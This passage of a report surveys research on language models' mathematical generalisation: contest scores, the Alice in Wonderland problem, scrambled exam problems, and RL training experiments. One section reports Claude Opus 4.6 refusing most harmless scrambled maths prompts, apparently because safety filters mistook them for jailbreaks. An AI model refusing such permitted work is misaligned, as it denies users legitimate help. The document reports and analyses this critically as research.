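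The weakness in proofs did not last long. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each announced a score of 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Publicly available models were well behind. GPT-5 scored 16 in MathArena's test, below the 19 required for a bronze medal, even though it could choose the best of 32 attempts at each proof. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that models such as o3-mini had most of the necessary ability by March and needed only minor improvements. If so, the low USAMO scores were weak evidence of how well those models could handle new problems once they had learned to write proofs.

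### The newest contests

Contests graded only on the final answer no longer separate the best models. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and the February 2026 HMMT. MathArena has removed both contests from its current ranking, although they can still distinguish smaller models. Vals AI, an independent testing company, closed its *AIME* ranking in April 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 98.1% and two other models at 96.9%.

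Scores on proofs still varied widely in spring 2026. The middle column shows the average score on AIME, HMMT and two sets of especially hard problems from 2025 contests.

| Model | Final answers (%) | USAMO 2026 proofs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 98.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8 | 74.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3 | 95.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3 | 47.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.1 | 60.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5 | 51.2 |
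| Step 3.5 Flash | 66.1 | 44.6 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 are close on final answers but 21 percentage points apart on proofs. This looks like the pattern in Toloka's argument, but the exam has only six problems, so the gap is worth little more than one problem. Dekoninck and colleagues advise against using contests this small to compare models. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026) reports the software company's own test on the 2026 IMO, which also found a spread. GLM 5.2 scored 21 points out of 42, and a small Qwen model scored 16, the same as the median human contestant.

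MathArena now takes questions from recent research papers instead. It aims to publish a new edition of ArXivMath every month, in which each question has a single answer that a paper has just established. In the October 2026 edition, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 90.4%, Claude Opus 5.5 79.8%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 45.7% and DeepSeek V4.1 38.3%. With about 50 questions, the gap between first and last is far too large to be chance. Contamination is also unlikely to explain it, since Dekoninck and colleagues report that models almost always do about as well on editions published after their release as on earlier ones.

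The ranking was different when models had to write proofs that a computer could check. Opus 5.5 led with 47.2%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 35.8%. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that Opus may have led because it is better at coding.

Research questions also demand specialist knowledge, so a low score may reflect gaps in what a model knows. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* describes SOOHAK, a set of unpublished problems by 68 mathematicians, students and olympiad medalists. The top models scored similarly on its easier problems. On 340 problems at graduate and research level, Gemini 3 Pro scored 30% and GPT-5 26%. Open-weight models stayed below 15%, but so did Claude Opus 4.5, which is not open-weight and scored 10%. SOOHAK's makers suggest that open-weight models transfer less well to unpublished material because their training covered fewer niche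 subjects. But the easier problems were unpublished too, so novelty alone cannot explain why scores diverged only on the harder ones.

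## Simple problems with changed numbers and wording

Researchers can test a model's robustness by changing the numbers or wording of a problem that a child could solve. Missing knowledge is unlikely to explain a failure on such a problem, though it could explain one on a research question. According to the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a drop in accuracy after these changes reveals a lack of robustness, even if the model scores well on standard benchmarks.

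### The Alice in Wonderland problem

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues introduced a problem of this kind, called AIW, in *Alice in Wonderland* (2024) and published an expanded study, *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, in a journal in January 2026. The problem begins "Alice has N brothers and she also has M sisters," and the question is "How many sisters does Alice's brother have?"

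If all the children have the same parents, the brother's sisters are Alice and her M sisters, so the answer is M + 1, regardless of the number of brothers. Changing N and M should not change the difficulty, because the solver always has to find M and add one. The researchers kept both numbers at 7 or below so that the arithmetic stayed trivial. The last two columns of the table show the answers that two natural mistakes would produce.

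| Variation | Brothers (N) | Sisters (M) | Correct answer (M + 1) | Forgetting Alice (M) | Adding up Alice's siblings (N + M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

GPT-4, which is not a reasoning model, solved variation 4 almost every time and variation 3 almost never. It usually failed variation 3 by leaving Alice out of the count and answering 4.

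The researchers used three types of prompt. In the standard prompt, they asked the model to solve the problem and give its answer in a set format. In the thinking prompt, they also told it to think carefully and check its work, and in the restricted prompt, they forbade any text except the answer. Average accuracy depended somewhat on the prompt, but the large differences between variations appeared with all three.

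Each combination of model, variation and prompt had at least 30 trials. The standard error of a score from 30 trials is at most 9.1 percentage points, so chance cannot explain a swing from almost 0% to almost 100%.

The swings in accuracy may still exaggerate how much the model's behaviour changed. The researchers ran the models at a temperature of 0.1. Temperature controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, and at 0.1 the model nearly always picks the most probable option. Suppose the answer depends on a single choice, and the model gives the wrong option a probability of 60% and the right one 40%. A temperature of 0.1 in effect raises both probabilities to the tenth power and rescales them, so the model chooses wrongly 98% of the time. If changing the numbers in the problem reverses the two probabilities, accuracy jumps from 2% to 98%. The researchers report that other temperatures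 did not change the main pattern, so temperature is at most part of the explanation.

Most conventional models scored too low to show any swings in accuracy. Only GPT-4o (58.9%), Claude 3 Opus (50.7%) and GPT-4 (48.0%) averaged above 40%. Cohere's Command R+ scored 70.7% on GSM8K but never solved AIW.

### Three control problems

A model might fail AIW because it cannot handle family relations or simple addition. To test such explanations, the researchers kept the problem's first sentence and changed the question.

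| Control question | Answer | Explanation that a correct answer rules out |
|---|---|---|
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N | The model does not understand family relations |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M | The model cannot choose or carry out the right sum |
| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 | The model does not register that Alice is a girl, or cannot count the girls |

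A correct answer to any of the control problems shows that the model can read the sentence and its numbers. Models that failed AIW did well on these controls, and the swings in accuracy between variations mostly disappeared. The researchers concluded that the models had the basic skills but did not recognize the same structure in each variation. They call this a "hallmark of failure to generalize".

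NuminaMath-7B, a small model, did not fit this pattern. It had won a 2024 contest for AI systems, solving 29 of 50 olympiad-style problems from a private set. It scored close to zero on AIW, but its accuracy also varied strongly on the control about the total number of girls.

*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes AIW as a shift of perspective, in which Alice is the person who has sisters in the first sentence and one of the sisters in the question. The controls also don't test this shift. The question about Alice's sister does move to her viewpoint, but she and Alice have the same brothers, so a solver who ignores the shift still answers correctly.

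The failure may therefore lie in one specific skill rather than in generalization as a whole. But GPT-4 solved one of the four variations almost every time, and lacking the skill entirely would have lowered its accuracy on all of them. The results fit an unreliable skill better, especially at a temperature low enough to turn a slight preference into a near-certain answer.

### Reasoning models on five versions

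The researchers wrote four more versions of the problem:

- **AIW Extended** introduces Alice and her brother Bob, gives the number of Alice's sisters and Bob's brothers, and asks how many brothers Alice has.
- **AIW Friends** replaces brothers and sisters with male and female friends. It adds that everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else and has no other friends.
- **AIW+** is longer and asks for the number of cousins. In one variation, Alice has one sister and one brother. Her mother's childless sister has six nephews and nieces, three of whom are Alice and her siblings, which leaves three cousins. Her father's brother has two sons and five nephews and nieces, which gives 2 + 5 − 3 = 4 more cousins. The answer is seven.
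- **AIW Colleague Circles** describes two groups of colleagues and asks how many female colleagues Matilda has, who belongs to both.

The original and Extended versions had been public for some time, so the researchers did not use them for R1 or the distilled models (smaller models trained on a larger model's reasoning). The table shows average accuracy and the spread across variations.

| Version | o1-mini | o3-mini | R1 | Larger distilled models |
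|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Some spread | Not reported | Not tested | Not tested |
| Extended | Wide spread | Not reported | Not tested | Not tested |
| Friends | 52.9% on average, wide spread | Small spread | 58.8% on average, wide spread | 0.3% to 69.8% on average |
| AIW+ | Below 20% on most variations | Small spread | Wide spread | One model near 100% on variations 1 and 6, below 40% on variation 4 |
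| Colleague Circles | Wide spread | Above 90% on variation 4, below 10% on variation 1 | Wide spread | Level with R1 or better |

OpenAI's o1-preview did best overall. It solved the original, Extended and AIW+ versions nearly every time, but it averaged below 80% on Colleague Circles, where its accuracy differed between variations.

Reasoning training helped. On average across Friends, AIW+ and Colleague Circles, o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70%, and most of the larger open-weight reasoning models scored between 30% and 60%. The largest conventional models, including DeepSeek-V3, scored well below 20%.

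Scores on standard benchmarks were a poor guide to scores on Friends. The table gives percentages.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIW Friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0 | 64.7 | 69.8 |
| R1 | 97.3 | 79.8 | 58.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 94.5 | 70.0 | 53.7 |
| o1-mini | 90.0 | 63.6 | 52.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 89.1 | 41.7 | 15.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92.8 | 55.5 | 10.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.3 | 72.6 | 0.3 |

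As on several of Toloka's tests, R1 finished close to o1-mini and behind a larger o1 model. But it is risky to treat the table as a ranking of generalization. The top model, s1.1-32B, learned to reason from only about 1,000 examples of R1's reasoning, and Toloka's argument would imply that it generalizes better than R1. That is possible, but the evidence comes from only six variations of one short problem, and repeated trials of each variation don't make it broader.

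The 0.3% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is also odd, because a much smaller model in the same family scored 10.7%. A score that low suggests a systematic cause, such as a repeated misreading or a fault in how the program extracted the answer. It doesn't show sensitivity to numbers, because the results of a model that almost always fails hardly vary when the numbers change.

### Whether the variations are equally difficult

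The researchers' conclusion depends on the claim that the variations differ only in ways that should not matter. This is nearly true for the original problem, though two details complicate it.

The word order changes along with the numbers. Variations 1 and 4 mention the brothers first, while variations 2 and 3 mention the sisters first. GPT-4's best and worst variations differ in both respects, so it is unclear from the results which difference caused the swing. Either way, the model lacks robustness, since neither change should matter, but sensitivity to word order is a different weakness from sensitivity to numbers.

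A wrong method can also produce the right answer. In variation 3, adding up Alice's siblings gives 4 + 1 = 5, which is correct. GPT-4 still did poorly on this variation, but the coincidence could raise a weaker model's score. The researchers noticed that weak models sometimes reached correct answers through bad reasoning, and they corrected those cases by hand.

Ambiguity is a weak objection to the original problem. The problem does not specify that the children share both parents, so the brother could have half-sisters who are not related to Alice. But Alice would still be his sister, so the usual wrong answer, M, would still be wrong. The Friends version removes this kind of ambiguity by specifying that nobody has other friends, and the swings in accuracy remained.

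The longer versions are less clean tests. In AIW+, the sentence "Her mother has 2 brothers" is followed by one that begins "She also has 1 sister", and "she" could mean Alice or her mother. But o1-preview's high scores show that a model can find the intended reading. The numbers also create a special case in variation 4, where R1-Distill-Llama-70B did badly. Her father's brother has five nephews and nieces in total, and Alice and her four siblings make up all five, so her father's two sisters must be childless. In variations 1 and 6, where the same model scored close to 100%, those sisters do have children.

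The variations of Colleague Circles probably differ in difficulty. Alice has M female colleagues, one of whom is Matilda, and Bob's group contains one other woman. Matilda's female colleagues are therefore Alice, the remaining M − 1 women in Alice's group and the other woman in Bob's, which makes M + 1. A solver who mistakes Matilda for an additional person gets M + 2. In variation 4, M is 1, so Alice's only female colleague has to be Matilda and the mistake is easier to avoid. o3-mini scored above 90% on this variation but below 10% on variation 1, which has the same logic but sets M to 6.

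### Two tests for leaked problems

The original problem became public in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June and solved all four variations nearly every time. It did just as well when the researchers replaced Alice with Bob. On the Extended version, which was not yet public when Anthropic released the model, its accuracy dropped sharply and differed from one variation to another. The researchers suspect that the original problem had leaked into Claude's training data.

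To see whether a leak could produce this pattern, they experimented on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta that at first scored close to zero on the original problem. They then fine-tuned it on a mixture of general instructions and many examples generated from the AIW template. Afterwards it solved most variations of the original nearly every time and did well on the Bob version, but it still did poorly on the Extended version.

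The experiment shows that training on a template can produce a high score that does not carry over to a close variant of the problem, but it doesn't establish that this happened to Claude. Anthropic released the model only weeks after the problem was published, which left little time for the problem to leak into the training data, though developers can add material late in training.

The Extended version may also be harder for Claude models. Claude 3 Opus came out two months before the problem was public, so it could not have trained on the published version. It solved the original in about half of its attempts but also did badly on the Extended version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drop was larger, which fits a suspected leak, but part of that drop would probably have occurred without one.

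Later models are even harder to test with the original problem, because solved examples now circulate. *From Chains to Graphs* (2026), for instance, gives a complete solution to a version in which Alice has three sisters and four brothers.

### One template and older models

AIW shows that a model can score well on hard mathematics and still behave erratically on an easy problem. It does not establish how often this happens, because the researchers built the study around a problem on which they had already seen models fail. They name the lack of variety in their problems as a key limitation.

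GSM-Symbolic, by Mirzadeh and colleagues, is a broader test that varies the problems in GSM8K in a similar way. *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* reports that GPT-4o's accuracy varied by only 7 points there, compared with 67 points on AIW, and suggests that problems like those in GSM8K had leaked into training and hidden the weakness. It is equally possible that most school problems contain no trap like forgetting to count Alice, in which case AIW is unusually sensitive to a weakness that few problems expose.

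Newer models also have weak spots of this kind, at least when experts look for them. In the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), specialists use their knowledge of mathematical conventions and unstated assumptions to edit olympiad-style problems without changing the answer. After such edits, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b fell from 70% to 20% on one problem. This result shows that such failures are possible, but it comes from a deliberate attack on a single problem, so it doesn't show how common they are or how much performance drops on average.

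The AIW results are old, which limits what they can show about current models. The newest OpenAI model in the study, o3-mini, was already a year old when the journal published the study. No AIW scores appear to have been published for any model released in 2026. Current models may well solve every version, but a high score on the original would now be weak evidence of generalization because the problem has been public for so long.

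### Scrambled exam problems

More recent evidence comes from a test that changes the text of a problem much more drastically. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, applied 13 changes to the problems of the AIME mathematics exam from 2024 and 2025. The numbers, the logic and the answer stay the same. The changes fall into four groups:

| Group | Changes |
|---|---|
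| Substituted words | Inserting "not not" before words; swapping words for their opposites, with a key; wrapping words in labels, with a key |
| Two problems mixed together | Alternating line by line, word by word or character by character |
| Reversed order | Reversing the order of the sentences, the order of the words, or the letters within each word |
| Text laid out on a grid | Writing in a zigzag across several rows, around the edge of a rectangle, or back and forth along rows or columns |

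For example, reversing the letters in each word turns "Find the least prime" into "dniF eht tsael emirp". Except for "not not", which needs no explanation, the prompt states the rule in plain English and tells the model to decode the text before solving the problem. The researchers ran each closed model eight times per problem and each open-weight model 16 times.

Averaged over the 13 changes, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, two leading models. The five open-weight models did much worse, with average drops of up to 54%, and some fell to zero on individual changes. Substituting words had little effect on any model, but laying the text out on a grid caused large drops. On the 2024 exam, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along rows and 65% when it ran up and down columns. Qwen3-30B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 16% and about 1% on the same two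 layouts.

Golikov and colleagues infer that the reasoning of open-weight models is overfitted to ordinary text, meaning that it works well only in the format the models saw in training. Several other causes could contribute, including the extra task of decoding the text, which is hard for a model that processes text as tokens instead of letters. A model that decodes one number wrongly will fail the problem even if it reasons perfectly from there. The benchmark's makers nevertheless consider the difficulty unchanged because a person can decode the text with pen and paper.

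Model size and the limit on response length may also matter. The open-weight models have between 7 billion and 120 billion parameters. The full R1 has 671 billion, but the test included only a smaller distilled version. Responses were limited to 32,000 tokens, and any that reached the limit counted as wrong. On the rectangle puzzle, Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and solved nothing, so many of its attempts were probably cut short. The limit cannot explain Qwen3-30B's failure on text in columns, where it used only about 13,000 tokens.

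The leading models' small drops may make them look slightly more robust than they are, because the AIME problems were public long before these models came out. A model that has memorized a problem may need to decode only part of it.

Another experiment used unscrambled problems to separate reasoning from decoding. Each model was asked to solve several unrelated problems in one response, and only the last was scored. Every open-weight model did worse on the last problem as the number of earlier ones increased, which decoding cannot explain because nothing was scrambled.

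The researchers attribute the errors to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text as it writes. In the models they examined, the middle and late layers placed 10% to 16.5% of their attention on the earlier problems while working on the fourth. This is consistent with their explanation but does not show that the misplaced attention caused the errors.

Scrambled text is also far from what most users write. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) proposes a test with seven kinds of change, including paraphrases, new layouts and added background material, each at five levels of severity. It cites earlier findings that trivial format changes can cause large swings in accuracy. Unlike a single average over drastic changes, a graded test can show whether a model fails at the first small edit or only when the text becomes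 nearly unreadable.

### Why a refusal is not a reasoning failure

Claude Opus 4.6 had an average drop of 52%, almost as large as that of the worst open-weight model. It refused most of the symbol-manipulation prompts, and Golikov and colleagues attribute the drop to these refusals rather than bad reasoning. They suspect, but did not test, that Claude's safety filters mistook the scrambled text for a jailbreak (an attempt to get a forbidden request past the model's safeguards).

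A model that refuses has not attempted the problem, so the result carries no information about whether it could have solved it. If a model refuses a share r of the prompts and solves a share a of those it attempts, its score is

(1 − r) × a

A model that refuses half the prompts and solves 96% of the rest scores 0.5 × 0.96 = 48%, the same as a model that attempts every prompt and gets 48% right. The first model might need only a better filter, while the second needs to get better at decoding or mathematics.

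Refusals still matter to users, because a model that refuses a harmless question after they reword it lacks robustness, whatever the cause. But Claude's score doesn't show that it generalizes as poorly as a model with 7 billion parameters.

Even if Claude had accepted every prompt, it might not have matched GPT-5.4. It refused mainly the prompts that require working with individual characters, where several other models did worst, so its accuracy on the prompts it accepted may overstate how well it would have done on the rest. Researchers could test this by rewording the instructions until Claude accepts the same scrambled problems.

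## Experiments that control what the model was trained on

Open-weight models may do badly on scrambled exam problems because their training data contained little text in that form, but only their developers could check. Every comparison of commercial models on unusual tests has the same problem. Some researchers avoid this by training a model themselves. They choose the training problems, choose test problems that differ from them in a known way, and give the model the same test before and after training. The model's size, harness and earlier training stay the same, so any change in the score beyond chance must come from the added training.

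Most of these studies start with a model that a company has already trained on unknown text, so they control only the training that follows.

### OMEGA: three steps beyond the practice problems

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, wrote 40 templates from which a program generates mathematics problems and calculates the answers. The problems require about as much knowledge as the AIME exam. Each template calls for one method of solution, so the researchers know which methods a model has practised. They then test it on three kinds of new problem:

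- **Harder cases of a known problem.** The model practises counting the rectangles whose sides lie along the sides or diagonals of a regular octagon. The test uses a figure with 12 sides.
- **Combinations of known skills.** The model practises finding the highest common factor of two whole numbers and, separately, the real roots of a polynomial. The test asks for the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These equal (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1.
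- **Problems that need a new strategy.** The model practises questions such as how many five-letter words one can make from three c's, two a's and two t's. Adding up six cases gives 130. The test asks for the number of words of length n when there are n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Listing cases becomes hopeless as n grows, but there is a shortcut. With unlimited letters there would be 3ⁿ words, and only three of them use one letter n times, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

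The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on 1,000 problems in each experiment. They used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each problem several times and training makes the attempts that score above the average for that problem more likely. For the harder cases, they trained the model on the two lowest difficulty levels and tested it on the next one. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

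| Experiment | Problems like those practised | Problems a step beyond |
|---|---|---|
| Harder cases, average | +38 | +19 |
| Harder cases, logic puzzles | +61 | +53 |
| Harder cases, geometry | +31 | +8 |
| Combined skills | up to almost +70 | usually small, at best +15 |
| New strategy, matrix rank | +56 | −30 |

The averages come from a summary by Dziri (2025), in *OMEGA*, a post with the same title as the paper.

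Training on easier problems helped with harder ones, but the benefit disappeared at higher difficulty levels. In finding highest common factors, training on levels 1 and 2 raised the score at level 3 from 6% to 10%, but training on levels 1 to 4 left the score at level 5 unchanged at 3%.

The results on combined skills make the model look worse at combining them than it is. After training, it solved only 22% of one type of practice problem, so it had not learned that skill well enough to combine it reliably with another. Even if it solved 70% of the practice problems for each of two skills and combined the skills perfectly, it would solve only about 49% of problems that required both. Some combined problems also require more than the two skills. In the example above, the shared factor x² + 1 has no real roots, so a solver who found the real roots of both polynomials, as in the practice problems,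 would conclude that they have no common factor.

On problems that need a new strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. One setting improved by 10 points, but only because the old method still worked on some easy variants. In the matrix-rank setting, the model solved 70% of the test problems before training and 40% after training with the standard method. Sun and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning can entrench a familiar method at the expense of better ones.

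They also tested R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini without training them. All four did well on the easiest levels, but their accuracy fell towards zero on the hardest. In about 38% of R1's wrong answers at the lowest level, its reasoning had contained the right answer before R1 rejected it. On harder matrix problems, R1 used less of its reasoning for calculation and more for guessing the answer, much as it had on the radio puzzles.

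### When practice on separate skills carries over

Later studies reached different conclusions from OMEGA about combinations. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, a follow-up on programming that shares four researchers with OMEGA, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write simulations of bouncing balls. The model practised six features separately, such as a rotating box, a moving box and gravity. On tests that combined two of these features, its accuracy rose from almost zero to between 60% and 70%. The researchers suggest that one program can contain separate code for each feature, whereas OMEGA's combinations require a new line of reasoning. Accuracy stayed near zero on simulations that needed a qualitatively different solution, as it did on such problems in OMEGA.

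The same study shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model something it could not do at all. The researchers invented a programming notation for Manufactoria, an old computer game about sorting robots by their coloured tapes, so no model could have seen it. Before training, the model failed every problem in one family with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary GRPO did not help, because it learns from differences between attempts and every attempt had failed. The researchers began instead with partial credit for each test case a program passed, then switched to giving credit only to programs that passed every test. The model solved under 1% of the problems for about 450 more training steps, then improved suddenly until it solved them all. The same method failed on a harder family.

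He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found a more one-sided pattern in models that practised either single operations on a list or another data structure, or sequences of operations. For example, a model given the list [1, 2, 3] might have to insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1 (counting from 0), which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. Models that practised sequences also got better at single operations, but practising single operations helped little with sequences. A model that has only practised single operations has never had to use its own intermediate results, where an early mistake makes the later results wrong too.

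Several results suggest that models need some experience of combining skills before reinforcement learning can build on it. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen worked examples with two parts learned to handle three to five parts, while a model that knew the separate skills but had seen no combinations did not improve. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) also concludes that separate skills are necessary but not sufficient. However, in an experiment by Yuan and others, cited by He and colleagues, reinforcement learning did teach a model to nest text operations. *Select and Improve* acknowledges the tension between that result and its own.

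Differences in what the models already knew could explain the conflict. To control for this, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on artificial word problems. The models first learned problems with two to ten arithmetic operations. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning at various levels and counted how many problems a model could solve at least once in 128 attempts. This measure separates whether a model can solve a problem at all from how consistently it does so.

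On problems with up to ten operations, reinforcement learning improved the models' first attempts but not their results over 128 attempts, so they became more consistent without gaining new abilities. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, extended what they could do, even to problems with 15 to 20 operations. The researchers call this range of difficulty, where the models succeed only occasionally, the "edge of competence".

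Another experiment changed the setting of the problems, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school, but kept the arithmetic the same. Reinforcement learning could transfer the skill to the new setting when that setting made up 1% of the early training data, but not when it made up 0.1% or less. A model may therefore struggle with a long-tail subject because the subject was slightly too rare in the early data, even if the later training was sound.

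### The Oracle Performance Gap

A fresh exam, such as next year's AIME, is a check on whether a model has seen the questions. Chen and colleagues, whose small test of narrow training came up earlier, asked how much seeing the questions helps in reinforcement learning. The published version of their study appeared in July 2026. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training set and another, the "oracle", directly on its test set, then gave both the test. The Oracle Performance Gap (OPG) is the oracle's advantage as a share of its score:

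OPG = (oracle's score − other copy's score) / oracle's score

With supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, the oracle scored 64.2% on the MATH benchmark and the other copy 42.0%. The gap is (64.2 − 42.0) / 64.2 = 34.6%. With reinforcement learning, the scores were 74.00% and 74.04%, a gap of −0.05%. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with accuracy and gaps in percent. HeadQA contains Spanish medical exam questions, and DeepScaler contains competition mathematics problems.

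| Benchmark | Before training | RL on 10% of the training set | RL on the whole training set | RL on the test set | Gap, RL | Gap, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 73.6 | 74.0 | 74.0 | −0.05 | 34.6 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 88.8 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.2 | 4.7 |
| DeepScaler | 35.7 | 42.1 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 0.7 | 36.0 |
| HeadQA | 52.2 | 72.9 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 0.5 | 32.0 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the tiny gaps to redundancy. They think the training and test sets are so alike that training on one works as well as training on the other, so a high score on unseen questions is no longer strong evidence of generalization. The gap also stayed small with another model family, another training algorithm and three more benchmarks outside mathematics.

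A simpler explanation is that reinforcement learning gave the model feedback only on whether its own answers were right. In fine-tuning, the model sees the solution and can memorize it. Here it made just five attempts at a problem each time and learned nothing if all five failed, so the oracle could not learn answers that were beyond it. On three of the four benchmarks, training on a tenth of the training set produced at least 90% of the improvement, which suggests that much of the training brought out abilities the model already had. Dziri cites a related finding that Qwen models can gain more than 10 points on mathematics even when the rewards are random.

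The contrast with fine-tuning is also less clear than the percentages suggest. On MATH, even the fine-tuned oracle scored below the original model's 68.8%, so the fine-tuning had itself hurt performance. For HeadQA, the paper lists identical scores for the original model and the fine-tuned oracle at both model sizes, which looks like a copying error.

The copy that had never seen the test questions did about as well as the one that had, so it generalized very well to new problems of the same kind. The small gap between them does not show that contamination is harmless, because it concerns only test questions seen during reinforcement learning. A model that reproduces HumanEval word for word has learned it by imitating text, which is closer to fine-tuning.

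### Tests of difficulty, distance and false rules

Chen and colleagues sorted MATH problems into five levels of difficulty and trained a separate model on each, to look for weaknesses that an average might hide. The five models' average scores were between 78.6% and 80.1%, but on the hardest level, the model trained on the easiest problems scored 52% and the one trained on the hardest scored 64%. Chen and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should report scores by level.

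That advice is sensible, but the 12-point gap is weak evidence for it because the second model was tested on the same problems it had trained on. On new problems at the hardest level, the scores were 50.0% and 52.5%. For a smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, they were 32.5% and 47.5%, a difference of about six problems out of what appear to be 40, or 1.4 standard errors. The researchers had also picked the best version of each model by its score on the same test.

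The distribution test uses five test sets that are progressively less like the practice set. From the most similar set to the least, the published changes for the larger model are +7.25, +6.5, +5.0, +1.25 and −2.5 points. The gain on the most similar set is less than half the 17.5 points in the 2025 version of the study. The loss on the least similar set could easily be chance, but the steady decline is stronger evidence, since five unrelated numbers would fall in that order only once in 120 times, and the smaller model's results declined in the same order. These figures support the idea that narrow practice helps less as the test problems become less like the practice problems.

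For the counterfactual test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote MATH problems so that the solver must apply a false rule given in the problem. In one problem, the rule for counting a number's divisors is to add one to each exponent in its prime factorization and then sum the results, instead of multiplying them. Since 12 = 2² × 3¹, the answer should be (2 + 1) + (1 + 1) = 5, but the model being tested multiplied as usual and answered 6. Accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on counterfactual ones for the larger model, and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the smaller one.

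Faulty problems can explain only a little of this drop, because three doctoral students checked a sample and judged about 95% of the problems solvable. The larger model still solved two in five, so Chen and colleagues go too far when they call the result definitive evidence that such a model recites instead of reasoning. The paper also gives no counterfactual scores from before the reinforcement learning, so the drop cannot be attributed to that training. The models may already have had the habit of reciting.

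### The Deep Reasoning Dataset: when problems get longer

In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) controlled the length of the problems and did not train any models. In their Deep Reasoning Dataset, a model receives a jumbled list of one-way links between numbered points and has to find a path from one point to another. For example, given the links 2→3, 4→1, 3→6, 5→4 and 5→3, it might have to get from 5 to 6. From 5, it can go to 3 or 4, and looking one step further shows that only 3 leads to 6.

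The lookahead is the number of steps one has to look ahead to choose the right first move, which is two here. Even the hard problems in NLGraph, an older benchmark, have an average lookahead below about 1.8, and R1 and o3-mini solved 96% and 99% of them. The new dataset has lookaheads of up to 800. Accuracy dropped sharply for every model, and for the reasoning models it collapsed at a lookahead of roughly 100 to 200. When the researchers turned the links into sentences such as "If someone is imuack then they are detmi" and asked for the next step of a proof, the collapse came at a much smaller lookahead, about 16 to 32.

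Small errors that add up over many steps are a better explanation for this than token limits, since R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their limits and tended to write less on the longest problems. A model that missed one link in 100 would complete 100 steps 37% of the time and 200 steps only 13%. The researchers read 20 responses in which R1 wrongly concluded that no path existed, and in 15 of them R1 had missed a link it had already mentioned. In a simpler version without branches, accuracy also fell as the path grew, but all the models did almost perfectly when the links appeared in the right order. The models could evidently follow a path but had trouble finding the next link in a long, jumbled list.

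Rameshkumar and colleagues take the collapse as a sign that reasoning models cannot generalize beyond the complexity of their training data. But they do not know what that data contained, and an accumulation of small errors would produce a similar collapse even on a familiar task.

They also measured how often such long problems occur in practice. In a large database of linked facts and in a pool of 24 other collections, a lookahead of 100 is at the 99th percentile, so almost all cases fall below the point where the models' performance collapses. In a collection of real mathematical proofs, however, the median length is 16 lines and a quarter have more than 32, which would put many of them in the range where the models failed. This comparison is loose because the researchers used the number of lines as a stand-in for lookahead, and a long proof may need little search at each step.

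### Boolean circuits, with and without code

If the models fail because they cannot carry out a long calculation without making a mistake, using a computer program should help. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) tested this in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* with random Boolean circuits, whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. Each circuit consists of terms, and each term has its own switch and uses three of 12 shared inputs. A term equals 1 only if its switch is on and all three of its inputs are 1. The circuit outputs 1 if an odd number of terms equal 1.

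The model receives the terms found so far and 32 examples of inputs with their outputs, and must name the three inputs of the next term. Suppose the two terms found so far equal 1 and 0 in an example whose output is 0. The next term must then equal 1, because only an even number of 1s gives 0. Any input that is 0 in that example cannot belong to the next term. Repeating this for the other examples narrows down the 220 possible answers.

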